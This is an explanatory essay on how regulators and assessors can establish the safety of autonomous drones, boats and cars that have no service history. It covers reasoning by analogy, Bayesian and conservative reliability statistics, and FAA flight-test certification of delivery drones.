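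People can easily pick the comparison that suits them. The U.S. Air Force's *RPAs meet mission goals safe and on time* compares 3.23 drone losses per 100,000 hours with a general aviation mishap rate of "more than 12", and quotes a safety specialist who would rather have the drones flying over his house. But the drone figure counts only lost aircraft, while general aviation statistics also include accidents that the aircraft survived.

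Model flyers attribute their safety record to the operator's responsibility for the flight, so their explanation does not apply to an autonomous delivery drone. In testimony to Congress for the Academy of Model Aeronautics, Hanson (2015) called the operator's final responsibility for safe flight one of aviation's primary principles. He objected that relying solely on technology would shift that responsibility to manufacturers and software developers, which is what happens with an autonomous delivery drone.

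The comparison could also arguably ignore aircraft altogether, because the parcel would otherwise travel by van. A comparison with vans would probably count deaths per delivery rather than per hour.

### The case for comparing anyway

Some engineers and lawyers think the novelty of autonomy is exaggerated. Xu and Borson, in *The Future of Legal and Ethical Regulations for Autonomous Robotics*, define autonomy as making choices by rules set in advance, without human intervention at the time. By that definition, a traffic light that responds to pressure sensors is autonomous in some sense, and so is a device that doses medicine based on biological readings. Regulators have dealt with such machines for years. Each field has also worked out how much risk people will tolerate, which is more for phones than for nuclear plants. Xu and Borson argue that a general law of autonomy would not draw on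 that knowledge, so autonomous cars should come under car rules and autonomous medical devices under medical rules.

In a later paper, *A Path Dependent Approach for Characterizing the Legal Governance of Autonomous Systems* (2022), Borson and Xu predict that regulators will do this anyway, because adapting an existing regime costs less than building a new one. The rules for ships, military drones and robotaxis fit the prediction well. Existing regimes can also have a route for products without a predecessor. Borson and Xu give the example of IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic eye disease in images. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it through its "de novo" process for new types of device, and required software verification and performance testing.

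Their position is even stronger because piloted airliners have long had software errors whose rate cannot be measured, and aviation has a working method for dealing with them in development assurance.

This argument is persuasive about who should regulate autonomous machines, which hazards regulators should worry about, and how much risk they should accept. It is a much weaker reason to count an older machine's hours as evidence. An engineer can list every combination of inputs from a traffic light's few sensors, but nobody can do that for a drone's camera. A method that works for one can therefore fail for the other, even if they differ only in complexity. Development assurance also depends on a correct specification, which the drone that landed on the conservatory did not have.

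Borson and Xu partly concede this. They expect adaptation to work reasonably well for incremental changes, such as more capable automation in crewed aircraft, but less well for technologies with no regulatory analogue. For those technologies, regulators may impose rules that do not fit, such as requiring an operator for a machine that would work better without one.

#### Borrowing from the road

In 2020, Howard and colleagues looked outside shipping for help. They chose road vehicles because cars and ships both have to combine data from many sensors, both can collide if they misread their surroundings, and neither is sure to have an experienced operator who can step in. The car industry also had standards for autonomy that shipping lacked.

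A car can stop in seconds, while a ship may need minutes and will usually have to steer around an obstacle. A few seconds' hesitation is dangerous on a motorway but seldom matters at sea. A car might run for ten hours a day, but a cargo ship may have to run for weeks with nobody aboard to repair it. If the software has a problem, some ships can hold their position automatically until an operator is available.

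The material borrowed from road-vehicle safety is mostly a set of questions, so it still applies at sea. A shipbuilder can ask which conditions trigger a dangerous misperception without assuming that the answer for a car applies. But one of the two main safety standards borrowed, the 2019 version of ISO 21448, was explicitly for systems with an alert driver ready to take over. Anyone who applied it unchanged to a crewless ship would have been assuming that such a person was there.

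Designs borrowed from other industries have a similar problem. Bain (2025), in *The UK Naval Authority Glidepath to Certified IMO Degree 4 Autonomy*, warns that such a design probably reflects the original industry's priorities. It may fail in different ways at sea, and its new owner may not tolerate risks that previous customers accepted.

#### Keeping the purpose of the rule

The most careful form of analogy carries over the reason for each rule. Cook, Dietrich and colleagues (2025) apply this method to the FAA's rules for small airplanes in *A Safety Intent-Based Application of Part 23 “Pilot” and “Flightcrew” Requirements*, a white paper from the standards body ASTM. They identify the hazard a rule was meant to prevent, set criteria for preventing it on the new aircraft, and choose tests or analyses to show that the aircraft meets them. For example, one rule exists so that a pilot can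 put out a fire without leaving the seat. On an uncrewed aircraft, the applicant would instead test an automatic system for detecting and suppressing fires. Where a rule requires that flying the airplane not take exceptional skill, the applicant would show that the automatic controls perform repeatably across the aircraft's operating limits.

The method also accounts for the missing crew. Engineers may class a failure as minor because a pilot can deal with it, and the white paper sets a limit of one in a thousand for such failures. Without the pilot, the same failure could be catastrophic, and the limit would tighten to one in ten million, the figure the paper uses for these small aircraft. Cook and colleagues conclude that regulators do not need to make every target stricter to compensate for the pilot's absence, because the existing analysis already tightens the limit wherever that absence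 makes a failure more serious.

That is right wherever an engineer wrote the pilot's intervention into the analysis, but it does not help with the sticking controller that a skipper corrects out of habit. The rules have a similar gap. Many came from what the white paper calls "hard-bought experience", and a hazard that pilots always handled quietly may never have caused the accident that would have led to a rule.

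Purposes have one big advantage over records because they still apply after a company updates its software or replaces the design. For example, an aircraft has to cope with a fire whatever software version it runs.

The perception problem remains in a fully automated aircraft. About 40 percent of the rules that mention or imply a pilot concern information going to or from the crew. Cook and colleagues consider such rules inapplicable if a function is fully automated and nobody on board has duties. The aircraft must then notice and respond by performing a list of functions, and the applicant has to show that the list is complete. Cook and colleagues acknowledge that no industry guidelines yet deal with the enormous variety of operating environments, and that an applicant would need such guidelines to validate the list. This admission is notable because several of the contributors work for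 companies developing such aircraft, including Wisk and Joby.

### Which parts still compare

Rajabally and Wylie divide what a system does into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting, and observe that conventional systems tend to do mainly the first or the last. This division helps show what an older system's record can cover. Hardware in similar use is still comparable, including the survey boat's hull and motor and the physical reliability of a drone's camera. The consequences of an accident are comparable too, since a ten-kilogram object falling at a given speed does much the same harm whoever was flying it. If model flyers had recorded their crashes as well as their claims, their record of accident consequences would be useful for assessing delivery drones. Understanding and deciding have no such history, except perhaps in earlier versions of the same software operating in the same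 places.

The UK Naval Authority, which certifies vessels for the Ministry of Defence, already divides the work in roughly this way. An owner applies a known boat code and treats autonomy as a "special feature" with its own evidence. Bain reports that this flexibility has let the authority certify more than 50 uncrewed boats, all at the level where a person controls the boat remotely.

For fully autonomous operation, the authority offers three routes. The owner can keep the vessel away from other traffic, typically by three nautical miles, with an operator able to take over if anything comes closer. An independent assessor can test in simulation how the vessel applies the collision rules. Or the owner can show that the vessel detects objects at least as far away as a human operator on board would. This third route still compares the vessel with something, but with a person's eyesight instead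 of another boat's record, and the owner can measure the vessel's detection range and the person's on the same stretch of water.

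## How much testing would replace the missing record, and how much can be borrowed?

A regulator could avoid arguments about similarity by making the applicant run the new machine until it had a long enough record of its own. Whether this is practical depends on the target. A hundred delivery drones flying nonstop could show within two weeks that serious faults occur less than once in 10,000 hours. The same hundred would have to fly for more than 3,000 years to show a rate below once in a billion hours, the standard airliners have to meet.

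An applicant may be able to do part of the testing and make up the rest with evidence from other systems. Statisticians have worked out how much testing such evidence can replace, and it is usually less than applicants hope.

### Testing from scratch

Suppose a machine fails at random, at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). A tester who wants 95 percent confidence that the rate is below a target picks t so that a machine exactly at the target would have only a 5 percent chance of a clean run. For a confidence of 1 − α in general:

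e^(−λt) = α, so t = ln(1/α) ÷ λ

At 95 percent confidence, a test with no failures must last about three divided by the target failure rate, because ln(1/0.05) is about 3. If the machine fails once, the tester can continue until the chance of seeing one failure or none at the target rate falls to 5 percent. Solving e^(−λt)(1 + λt) = 0.05, where λ is the target rate and t is the length of the test, gives a total of about 4.7 divided by the target rate.

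| Target: one failure in | Hours with no failure | Hours with one failure | 100 machines running nonstop, no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4,700 | 30 hours |
| 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 47,000 | 12 days |
| 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 470,000 | 4 months |
| 1 million hours | 3 million | 4.7 million | 3.4 years |
| 10 million hours | 30 million | 47 million | 34 years |
| 100 million hours | 300 million | 470 million | 340 years |
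| 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 3,400 years |

The hours in the proven-in-use clauses fit the same formula. The 300 million hours in IEC 61508 correspond to a rate of one failure in 100 million hours at 95 percent confidence. The 1.2 billion hours in ISO 26262 correspond to one failure in a billion hours, but at only about 70 percent confidence.

The test is also hard to pass. A machine exactly at the target has a 95 percent chance of failing at least once during the test, and a machine ten times better than the target still has about a one-in-four chance. To have a 95 percent chance of finishing without a failure, a machine must be about 58 times better than the target.

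### Counting deaths or counting crashes

The best-known use of this arithmetic is in *Driving to safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND by Kalra and Paddock (2016), which calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing ln 20 by that rate, 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile, gives 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would need about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

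Kalra and Paddock estimated that the driving required ranges from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, with the high figures applying to developers who want to show a small improvement. If autonomous cars killed 5 percent fewer people per mile than human drivers do, a developer would need more than 200 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of showing, at 95 percent confidence, that the cars are safer at all. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. Robotaxi fleets have since driven on the order of 275 million miles, but mostly after entering service.

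Testing takes less driving when it measures more frequent events. American roads had 77 injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a car matches that rate. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, proposed counting crashes. From RAND's graph, he estimated that this would take about a million miles, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each. He argued that driverless cars will still have the seat belts and airbags that keep many crashes from becoming fatal. Thomas (2016) replied under the same title that the result holds only if the cars face the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers.

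Bishop's proposal is sensible for a first look at a new car, but it assumes that a crash is about as likely to kill as before. Software may well cause different kinds of crashes than human drivers do. A car that never scrapes a bumper but occasionally fails to brake for a pedestrian, whom its airbags would not protect, would have a low crash rate but a high death rate.

### Can developers shorten the test?

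A program's failure rate normally falls during testing as developers find and fix bugs. In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined whether extrapolating this decline would work for software as critical as an airliner's flight controls (*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*).

Butler and Finelli began with ordinary testing. If a system is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure has to be about 10 billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure, and testers running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years. Butler and Finelli noted that budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

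They then tried extrapolation on six programs from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six versions as the programmers removed bugs. On a log scale the points lay near a straight line and, when extended, the line reached the target after 23 bugs had been removed. Rarer bugs take longer to appear, however, and at ten inputs a second, finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. For the six programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even if the trend continued that far, which is a generous assumption.

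Running the tests faster than real time helps only when a system has long gaps between inputs. If a program receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could reach the target in about 16 days. A flight-control computer receives at least ten inputs a second, so there are no gaps to skip. Testers also have to decide whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than running the program.

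Computing has become far cheaper since 1993, which weakens part of the argument. A million simulated copies of a drone, each running at normal speed, would log 10 billion hours in about 14 months. But those hours are good evidence only if the simulated hazards are realistic and occur as often as they do in the real world. For example, a drone that cannot see thin wires would never hit one in a simulated town without them, however long the test ran. To rule out such gaps, the developer has to check the simulator against real operation, including the rare situations for which there is the least data.

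Also in 1993, Littlewood and Strigini asked what a clean record implies about the future. *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence for the Quantitative Assessment* (Littlewood and Wright, 1995) summarises the answer: a system that has run for x hours without failing in realistic conditions has only a 50:50 chance of running for another x hours without failing.

The result comes from Bayesian reasoning, in which an assessor starts with a spread of beliefs about the failure rate, called a prior, and updates it as evidence arrives. If the assessor starts with no preference among failure rates, a system that has run x hours without failure has a chance of x ÷ (x + t) of running another t hours without one. When t equals x, the chance is one half. A fleet of a thousand airliners might fly 90 million hours in its lifetime. To be 90 percent confident that the fleet will never have a particular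 kind of failure, the assessor would need nine times as many hours without that failure, or 810 million.

### What three good predecessors are worth

An assessor seldom starts with no preference, because other systems exist and some of them have good records. Littlewood and Wright built a model to show how much those records should count. It works as follows:

1. Each product has its own fixed probability of failing on a demand, meaning an occasion when it has to act. The outcome of one demand does not affect the next.
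2. Products belong to the same family if similar teams built them by similar methods to solve similar problems. Their failure probabilities differ, but all come from one distribution.
3. Nobody knows that distribution, so the assessor starts with a prior over the possible ones. In the worked example these are beta distributions, a flexible type with two parameters, a and b.
4. From the records of earlier products, the assessor learns about the distribution, and so indirectly about the new product. The new product's own tests bear on its own failure probability directly.

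In the example, three earlier products have each handled 10 million demands without failing, and the assessor wants to know whether a fourth will do the same. Littlewood and Wright tried twelve priors. With one that treats all values of a from 0 to 1 and of b from 1 to 2 as equally likely, the results are:

| Evidence | Chance that the fourth product survives 10 million (further) demands |
|---|---|
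| None | 0.06 |
| Three earlier products each survived 10 million | 0.75 |
| The fourth product itself survived 10 million | 0.96 |
| Both | 0.99 |

The jump from 0.06 to 0.75 is large, but even the best possible evidence from three predecessors leaves a one-in-four chance of failure. The fourth product's own record is much stronger evidence. Once the assessor has that record, the predecessors' evidence still cuts the remaining doubt from 0.04 to 0.01, and Littlewood and Wright point out that it is likely to cost the developer little or nothing.

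The 0.96 is much higher than Littlewood and Strigini's 50:50 because this prior puts a lot of weight on failure probabilities extremely close to zero. A run without failures is then evidence that the product is one of the nearly perfect ones. An assessor who does not believe such products are common should not use the figure.

Two products are "similar" here if an assessor who has seen neither in operation would not expect one to be more reliable than the other. The assessor can still be sure that their actual failure rates differ. Predecessors add so little because even an assessor who knows exactly how reliable three products are has only three samples from the distribution that will produce the fourth.

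Littlewood and Wright conjectured that, as the number of demands grows, the chance that the new product matches its predecessors tends to (k − 1)/k, where k is the number of products including the new one. A rough calculation supports this for the prior in the table. For a large number of demands n, a product from the family survives them all with probability about n^(−a). Averaged over a from 0 to 1, the chance that k products all survive is about 1 ÷ (k ln n). The chance that the first k − 1 survive is likewise about 1 ÷ ((k − 1) ln n), and dividing the first chance by the second cancels the logarithm and leaves (k − 1)/k. Three predecessors therefore give 3/4, and thirty would give 30/31, or about 0.97.

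Longer records for the same three predecessors would help much less. If each had survived a billion demands instead of 10 million, the same approximation would give the new product a chance of about 0.79 of surviving 10 million demands.

With no predecessors, k is 1 and the limit is zero. At 10 million demands, the approximation gives 1 ÷ ln(10⁷), which is the 0.06 in the table. The assessor then has only the prior and whatever testing the developer can afford. Many autonomous systems are close to this position, because the products with long records fail the test of indifference. Few assessors would be indifferent between a well-understood autopilot and a new detector that has to recognise wires from camera images.

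The figures depend on the prior, which Littlewood and Wright acknowledge is difficult to justify. If the assessor already knows almost exactly how reliability varies within the family, the predecessors' records add nothing. With one such prior, the chance of survival is 0.87 both before and after the assessor learns of them. Littlewood and Wright would welcome criticism that their results are not cautious enough, but would be suspicious of changed assumptions that produced much higher confidence.

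### From "similar" to "no worse"

Developers usually claim that a new product is better than the old one, or at least no worse. Such a claim can let more of the old record count as evidence for the new product than a claim of mere similarity would. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) worked out how much more. They consider IEC 61508 too "Draconian" in giving no credit for service by a slightly different version, since small changes rarely make a system much less reliable.

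They use conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning requires a complete prior, and few experts can honestly say how likely they consider every possible failure rate. The conservative version needs only a few beliefs that the expert can defend, then finds the prior consistent with those beliefs that gives the least confidence in the system.

In their example with a single system, a car company wants 95 percent confidence that its car causes at most one fatal event per 100 million miles, roughly the human rate. Its engineers aimed for one per 10 billion miles, and before any testing the company is 90 percent confident that they succeeded. The worst prior consistent with this belief puts 90 percent probability on a car that exactly meets the engineers' goal and 10 percent on one just worse than the human rate, which is the hardest kind of inadequate car to detect by test driving.

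The company therefore starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the good car and needs 19 to 1. Test driving has to raise the odds by a factor of 19/9, or 2.11, which takes ln(2.11) ÷ (10⁻⁸ − 10⁻¹⁰) = 75.5 million failure-free miles. Testing from scratch would take about 300 million.

The whole saving comes from the initial 90 percent. At 80 percent, the same calculation requires 157 million miles, and at 50 percent, 297 million, almost the full amount. At 95 percent, the company would not need to drive at all. A regulator should therefore ask where the 90 percent came from. For a familiar product, the regulator could check how often similar teams with similar confidence were right. For a car with no comparable predecessor, the number rests mainly on the quality of the development work, and nobody has a record of how well that predicts deaths per mile.

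#### A long record in another city

Salako and colleagues then add a second city. The company has already driven the car in City A and wants to launch it in City B. It is 90 percent confident that the car meets the engineers' goal in each city, and 95 percent confident that the car is no more dangerous in B than in A. Their formula gives these requirements for 95 percent confidence in B:

| Failure-free miles in City A | Failure-free miles needed in City B |
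|---|---|
| None | 81 million |
| 75.5 million | 51 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |

With 460 million miles driven in City A, the company needs less than a quarter of the driving in City B that it would need if it assessed B alone. This reduction depends on high confidence that B is no worse than A. If the company were only 80 percent confident, the miles in A would not reduce the driving required in B.

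In the last row, a longer clean record in A increases the driving required in B, a surprising result that follows from the 5 percent doubt about whether B really is no worse. In the worst case, that 5 percent is the probability that the car is almost perfect in A but just inadequate in B. Clean miles in A count against every possibility in which the car is less than almost perfect there, including the one in which it merely meets the engineers' goal. As those miles accumulate, the almost-perfect car becomes the most likely possibility, and the company has said nothing to rule out its being inadequate in B.

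Salako and colleagues expect readers to object that nobody believes this, because excellent performance in one city hardly suggests danger in another. They give three reasons why a worst-case prior might look absurd. The assessor may have left out something relevant that they know. The prior may be the extreme case of others that are quite plausible, and then it would be wrong to reject it only because its result is unwelcome. Or someone may have expressed the evidence incorrectly in mathematics.

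For autonomous machines, the worst case is sometimes realistic. The delivery drone, for example, could have a perfect record over the new estate, where the cables are buried, and still hit overhead wires in the older town. The developer can rule this out by comparing the hazards in the two places, but not by flying more hours over the estate.

A claim of "no worse" can sometimes be made without an older product. The same mathematics applies when A is a test track and B is the road. If the track reproduces each kind of hazard realistically but includes the difficult kinds more often than the road does, the car should do at least as well on the road. Adding an independent safety monitor can support a similar claim, because the system with the monitor should fail only in situations where it would have failed without one. Both claims remain uncertain, since testers can misjudge which hazards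 are difficult and a monitor can occasionally cause problems of its own. Salako and colleagues suggest estimating this uncertainty from how often such problems have occurred before, so this approach also relies on other systems' records.

### Many products or long service?

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, apply conservative inference to a family of similar products. They ask how likely the developer's process is to produce software with no faults, which would never fail however long it ran. This is a reasonable question about a simple shutdown system for a nuclear reactor, and perhaps about a simple monitor on a drone, but much less so about software that interprets camera images.

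In their simplest example, any faulty product fails once in 1,000 demands on average. The assessor starts with a 5 percent doubt that the process produces fault-free software at least 90 percent of the time. Ten earlier products that each passed 10,000 tests reduce that doubt to 2.1 percent. Fifty such products would reduce it to 0.05 percent, but giving each of the ten a million tests instead would leave it at 2.1 percent, because 10,000 tests would almost certainly have revealed a fault of this size already.

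This agrees with Littlewood and Wright's model, where more predecessors helped more than longer records. But the advantage of having more predecessors depends on how rarely a faulty product fails. If it fails only once in a million demands, 10,000 tests will usually miss the fault. Fifty products with 10,000 tests each then leave the doubt at 4.8 percent, while ten products with a million tests each bring it down to 2.9 percent. A fleet of many models, each in service only briefly, would therefore be poor evidence about rare and serious failures. Zhao and colleagues also doubt that an assessor will often have many earlier products to look at.

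### How pessimistic should a prior be?

Conservative inference can give results that seem perverse when the assessor supplies too few prior beliefs. Zhao and colleagues found that ten flawless predecessors could then raise the assessor's doubt, in one case from 5 percent to 5.7 percent. The flawless records made the assessor more confident that the process produced no unreliable software. But in the worst-case prior, the only process of that kind produced many very reliable but imperfect products and slightly too few perfect ones. When the assessor supplied more beliefs, flawless records usually reduced the doubt, as expected.

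*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) calculates how much extra testing this caution requires. Suppose a regulator wants a 99 percent chance that a safety system will handle its next 46 demands. If the assessor uses a prior that treats all failure probabilities as equally likely, 4,602 failure-free demands are enough. If the assessor keeps only the amount of probability that prior puts in each of three ranges, and assumes the worst about everything else, the requirement rises to about 47,000.

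Failures widen the difference between the numbers of demands the two priors require. With one failure, the ordinary prior requires 9,229 demands in total and the conservative one about 52,000. With some sets of limited beliefs, no amount of later success would be enough after a single failure.

Salako and Muhammad argue that the worst-case prior shows which unfavourable conclusions the assessor's evidence has not excluded, rather than what the assessor believes. This is their reply to the objection that the approach is too conservative, particularly when the software has handled nearly every demand. As the assessor supplies more detailed beliefs, the conservative answer approaches the ordinary one.

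This reply is reasonable, because the tenfold increase shows how much of the easier answer came from the assumed shape of the prior, and a regulator ought to know that. That doesn't mean the regulator should always demand the larger number. Doing so would amount to rejecting any system whose developer could not describe their prior beliefs in detail, which would most affect systems without predecessors. Zhao and colleagues suggest a more practical approach, in which the regulator and the applicant negotiate over each belief separately instead of arguing about the final claim.

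The same mathematics applies after a failure, when engineers usually fix the fault and restart the count from zero. In 1997, Littlewood and Wright showed that it is more cautious to keep the earlier results, including the failure, and assume that the fix made no difference.

### When a thousand tests are really one

All these calculations also assume that the tests are independent, meaning that passing one does not make passing the next more likely. This is often untrue in real operation, where a car may make several mistakes in a row in a snowstorm or go for weeks in fine weather without meeting anything difficult.

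Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examined what happens when an assessor is not quite sure that test results are independent. They used a target of one failure in 10,000 demands, which the secondary protection system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant had to meet. Their assessor sees a 5 percent chance that successes and failures come in clusters. This doubt makes little difference for modest numbers of tests, but as failure-free tests accumulate, the assessor's worst-case confidence peaks and eventually falls towards zero.

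The fall happens because clustering can be so extreme that, in the worst case, a system that passes its first test passes all the others. A system slightly worse than the target would then have a 99.99 percent chance of passing any number of tests, so a million successes would be no more informative than one. The longer the perfect run, the more it looks as if the tests are too easy or the testers are missing failures.

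*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes two ways to keep confidence from collapsing after a perfect run. One applies when the assessor has good reason to think that the software may contain no faults at all, which would explain the lack of failures. With a 70 percent belief in faultlessness and a 5 percent suspicion of clustering, confidence levels off at about 93 percent under their formula. Salako and Zhao do not think this option is available for driverless cars, whose machine-learning software cannot be expected to be faultless.

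The other solution is to observe some failures. Failures scattered among the successes are evidence against extreme clustering, and with enough further driving the assessor can become more confident than after a perfect run. No one should wait for deaths to get this reassurance, but testers can get some of it by planting known faults in a simulation and checking that their tests expose them.

Testers can also make independence more plausible by varying the conditions. If each hour were a separate test, 3,000 hours without a failure would support a claim that the harbour survey boat fails less than once per 1,000 hours. But if the boat spends all those hours in one harbour during one calm summer, they are closer to a single long test. The same hours spread over thirty harbours and four seasons would be much better evidence, though the owner would have to pay to move the boat.

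## When does a missing record lead to unaffordable or repeated tests?

The maker of a small drone can afford a few thousand hours of flight testing if it only has to do it once. But it may have to start again because it changed the software, because something failed near the end, or because a second authority wants its own evidence. This problem has arisen in some form with drones in the United States, crewless boats in Australia and a pilotless passenger aircraft in China.

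### Certified by flying

The FAA certifies drones as a special class because it has not established airworthiness standards for them. For drones it considers low-risk, it replaced most of the usual safety analysis with "durability and reliability" testing. The applicant must fly the drone in realistic conditions for an agreed number of hours without a serious failure.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Development of a Durability and Reliability Flight Demonstration Program* (2020) covers only electric drones that fly no higher than 400 feet, stay away from open-air crowds, and carry no more than 25,000 foot-pounds of kinetic energy. The Wingcopter 198, a 53-pound delivery drone, has a little under half that energy at its top cruising speed of 70 knots. One pilot may supervise up to 20 of them.

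The FAA's criteria for the Wingcopter, published in the Federal Register in March 2022, count four events as failures:

- loss of flight, meaning that the drone cannot complete its flight as planned, including because it hit something;
- loss of control;
- loss of containment, when the drone strays from its intended path or area;
- an emergency landing outside the operator's recovery area.

Opening a parachute also counts as a failure if the drone then comes down outside the recovery zone. The Small UAV Coalition, an industry group, objected that a drone that detects a fault and lands somewhere safe has done what it should. In its 2024 criteria for Wing's Hummingbird, another delivery drone, the FAA replied that this test measures the system's reliability, while separate tests cover the consequences of a failure. The distinction is fair because repeated landings in an empty field may be harmless,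 but the operator can't control whether the field will stay empty.

The applicant must report every flight a drone makes once it has begun the test, not only the best ones. The flights must include the worst combinations of weight, wind, temperature and other conditions, and the drone may not receive more maintenance than its manual prescribes.

ASTM translates the FAA's requirements into minimum demonstrations, each modest on its own. The applicant uses at least three drones, all with the same fixed hardware and software. For example, it makes three flights at 105 percent of the maximum takeoff weight, and three at night if it wants approval for night flying. A company that wants one pilot to supervise 20 drones has to fly all 20 at once. Testers also deliberately cause failures by stopping a motor, cutting the radio link during takeoff and landing, or disabling satellite navigation.

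### How many hours?

The FAA agrees on the number of test hours with each applicant in a "means of compliance", rather than setting it in the published criteria. The number depends on how and where the drone will fly. A drone spraying crops in the countryside needs fewer hours than the same drone delivering parcels in a city. One commenter on the Wingcopter criteria asked how the hours related to the operating environment, so that all applicants would be treated equally. The FAA explained the principle in the Federal Register but gave no figures, so outsiders cannot easily check whether two applicants faced the same test.

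An affordable test can support only a modest claim. To show with 95 percent confidence that a drone fails less than once in a given number of hours, a test must run three times that long without a failure, so 1,000 hours without a failure would show a rate below one in 333 hours. At one failure in 333 hours, a fleet flying a million hours a year would have 3,000 failures a year. Many would be harmless, but if all of them were crashes and one crash in 1,000 killed somebody, the fleet would kill three people a year. A clean test is therefore good at excluding poor designs, but much of the remaining safety has to come from the drone's low weight and speed.

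The Air Line Pilots Association, a union, suggested in its comments on the FAA's criteria that the 15-pound Hummingbird drone's systems for avoiding other aircraft and hazards should meet a set failure rate, such as one failure per billion flight hours. A hundred drones would have to fly for 3,400 years to demonstrate that rate. The FAA declined to prescribe a rate because it had already considered the drone's size, speed, altitude and operating limits when it wrote the criteria.

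But when the FAA proposed the Hummingbird criteria, it made a demand of its own that sounded impossible to meet. It said the drone must be able to detect any potential hazard on the ground, and tests must show that its landings always stay "well clear" of all people and obstacles. No finite number of landings can show what a drone will always do. Wing complained that this was beyond any practical level of testing and stricter than what the FAA expects of crewed aircraft. The FAA answered that it used such strong language because the system relies on automated decisions on board instead of a pilot's actions. It added that the words only emphasised what an acceptable test result would look like, and that the test plan would define "well clear". This makes the requirement achievable, but the applicant still has to negotiate what it means.

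Durability and reliability testing suits motors and batteries better than software, because a software fault with a rare trigger could easily go unnoticed in a few thousand hours of testing. EASA suggested that the FAA also require a structured development process for critical software, and reviewing that process would give another chance to find such faults. The FAA refused because it wanted to evaluate the drone as a whole and considered the flight tests sufficient for a low-risk aircraft. Obstacle detection and avoidance has its own test only if the applicant asks for approval of that feature.

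### Starting the count again

In 2022 the Small UAV Coalition asked that one failure not automatically restart the count of flights if the applicant found the cause and showed that it had fixed it. The FAA replied in the Federal Register that applicants were to show reliability by accumulating successful flight hours, and that it did not intend to make analysis part of the process. This left open whether a failure would restart the count. In 2024 the FAA said that a failure might require no extra hours, some extra hours, or a restart from zero, and that it would decide based on how much redesign it took to make a repeat unlikely.

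The cost of restarting depends heavily on how good the drone is. If T is the number of clean hours required and m is the average number of hours between failures, a drone that restarts after every failure will need on average

m × (e^(T/m) − 1)

hours to pass. For a requirement of 3,000 clean hours:

| Average hours between failures | Average hours flown before passing | Average number of failures on the way |
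|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 19,100 | 19 |
| 3,000 | 5,200 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 3,500 | 0.35 |

A good drone loses little by restarting, but the first row shows that a poor drone will eventually pass if its maker can afford to keep trying. Anyone who saw only the final 3,000 hours would conclude, at 95 percent confidence, that the poor drone fails less than once in 1,000 hours, although its true rate is exactly once in 1,000 hours. The requirement to report every flight protects against this, as long as the regulator gives weight to the earlier failures.

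Restarting the test makes sense when the redesign is so large that the old hours were effectively flown on a different machine. If engineers only replaced a cracked bracket, the hours flown by the motors and the software are still informative. A tester who carries on after one failure needs about 4,700 hours in total to support the same claim of one failure per 1,000 hours. Restarting would take fewer total hours if the failure came in the first 1,700 hours or so, and more if it came later.

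Design changes after certification cause a similar problem. EASA pointed out that a test with many flight hours would discourage applicants from changing the configuration. The FAA answered that the usual rules for changing a certified design apply, and that it was still developing procedures for drones certified in this way. The FAA's written terms for new models have become more lenient. If Wingcopter wanted to use its criteria for another model, it had to submit a new application, whereas Wing can ask to add a model to its existing certificate, and the same criteria will apply if the FAA finds them appropriate.

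### Four years for a drone

In 2022, the Matternet M2 delivery drone became the first non-military drone to earn an FAA type certificate, after four years of evaluation, according to AVweb's *First Drone Earns FAA Type Certificate*. Matternet says the process involved thousands of flights. The second was the Airobotics Optimus-1EX. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA grants type certificate for Airobotics emergency response and data collection drone* reported in 2023 that it also took four years. Wing applied in September 2018 and waited almost five and a half years, until February 2024, just for the final version of its requirements to take effect.

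Flight hours can explain only a small part of the delay. Three drones flying eight hours a day would complete 3,000 hours in about four months. Much of the delay came from a process that was new to everyone and handled each model separately. On the day it published the Wingcopter criteria, the FAA (2022) also issued criteria for the TELEGRID DE2020, with the same list of changes from the draft. It issued another near-identical set for a drone from Flirtey. When a commenter called the Wingcopter criteria generic, the FAA replied that they were specific to the project. It gave the same answer in the Flirtey document.

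A university team funded by the FAA followed several applicants through the process for 23 months. ASSURE's *Establish Risk-Based Thresholds for Approvals Needed to Certify UAS for Safe Operation* (2022) recommended eleven improvements to it. The FAA has since looked for a less case-by-case approach. Its *Fact Sheet BVLOS* describes a proposed rule, Part 108, under which manufacturers would test to industry consensus standards.

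AVweb reports that the M2 and several other drone models flew commercially under an exemption while they were being evaluated. The delay therefore did less harm, and a count of certificates greatly understates how much drones were flying.

### An exemption for every boat

Owners of crewless boats in Australia may repeat the application more often than the test. Horne (2022) described the problem in *Submission to Independent Review of Domestic Commercial Vessel Safety Legislation*, written for Trusted Autonomous Systems, a defence research centre that works with companies building such machines. The law requires every commercial vessel to have certificates of survey and operation. Autonomous vessels could not meet the conditions, so all of their owners had to seek exemptions.

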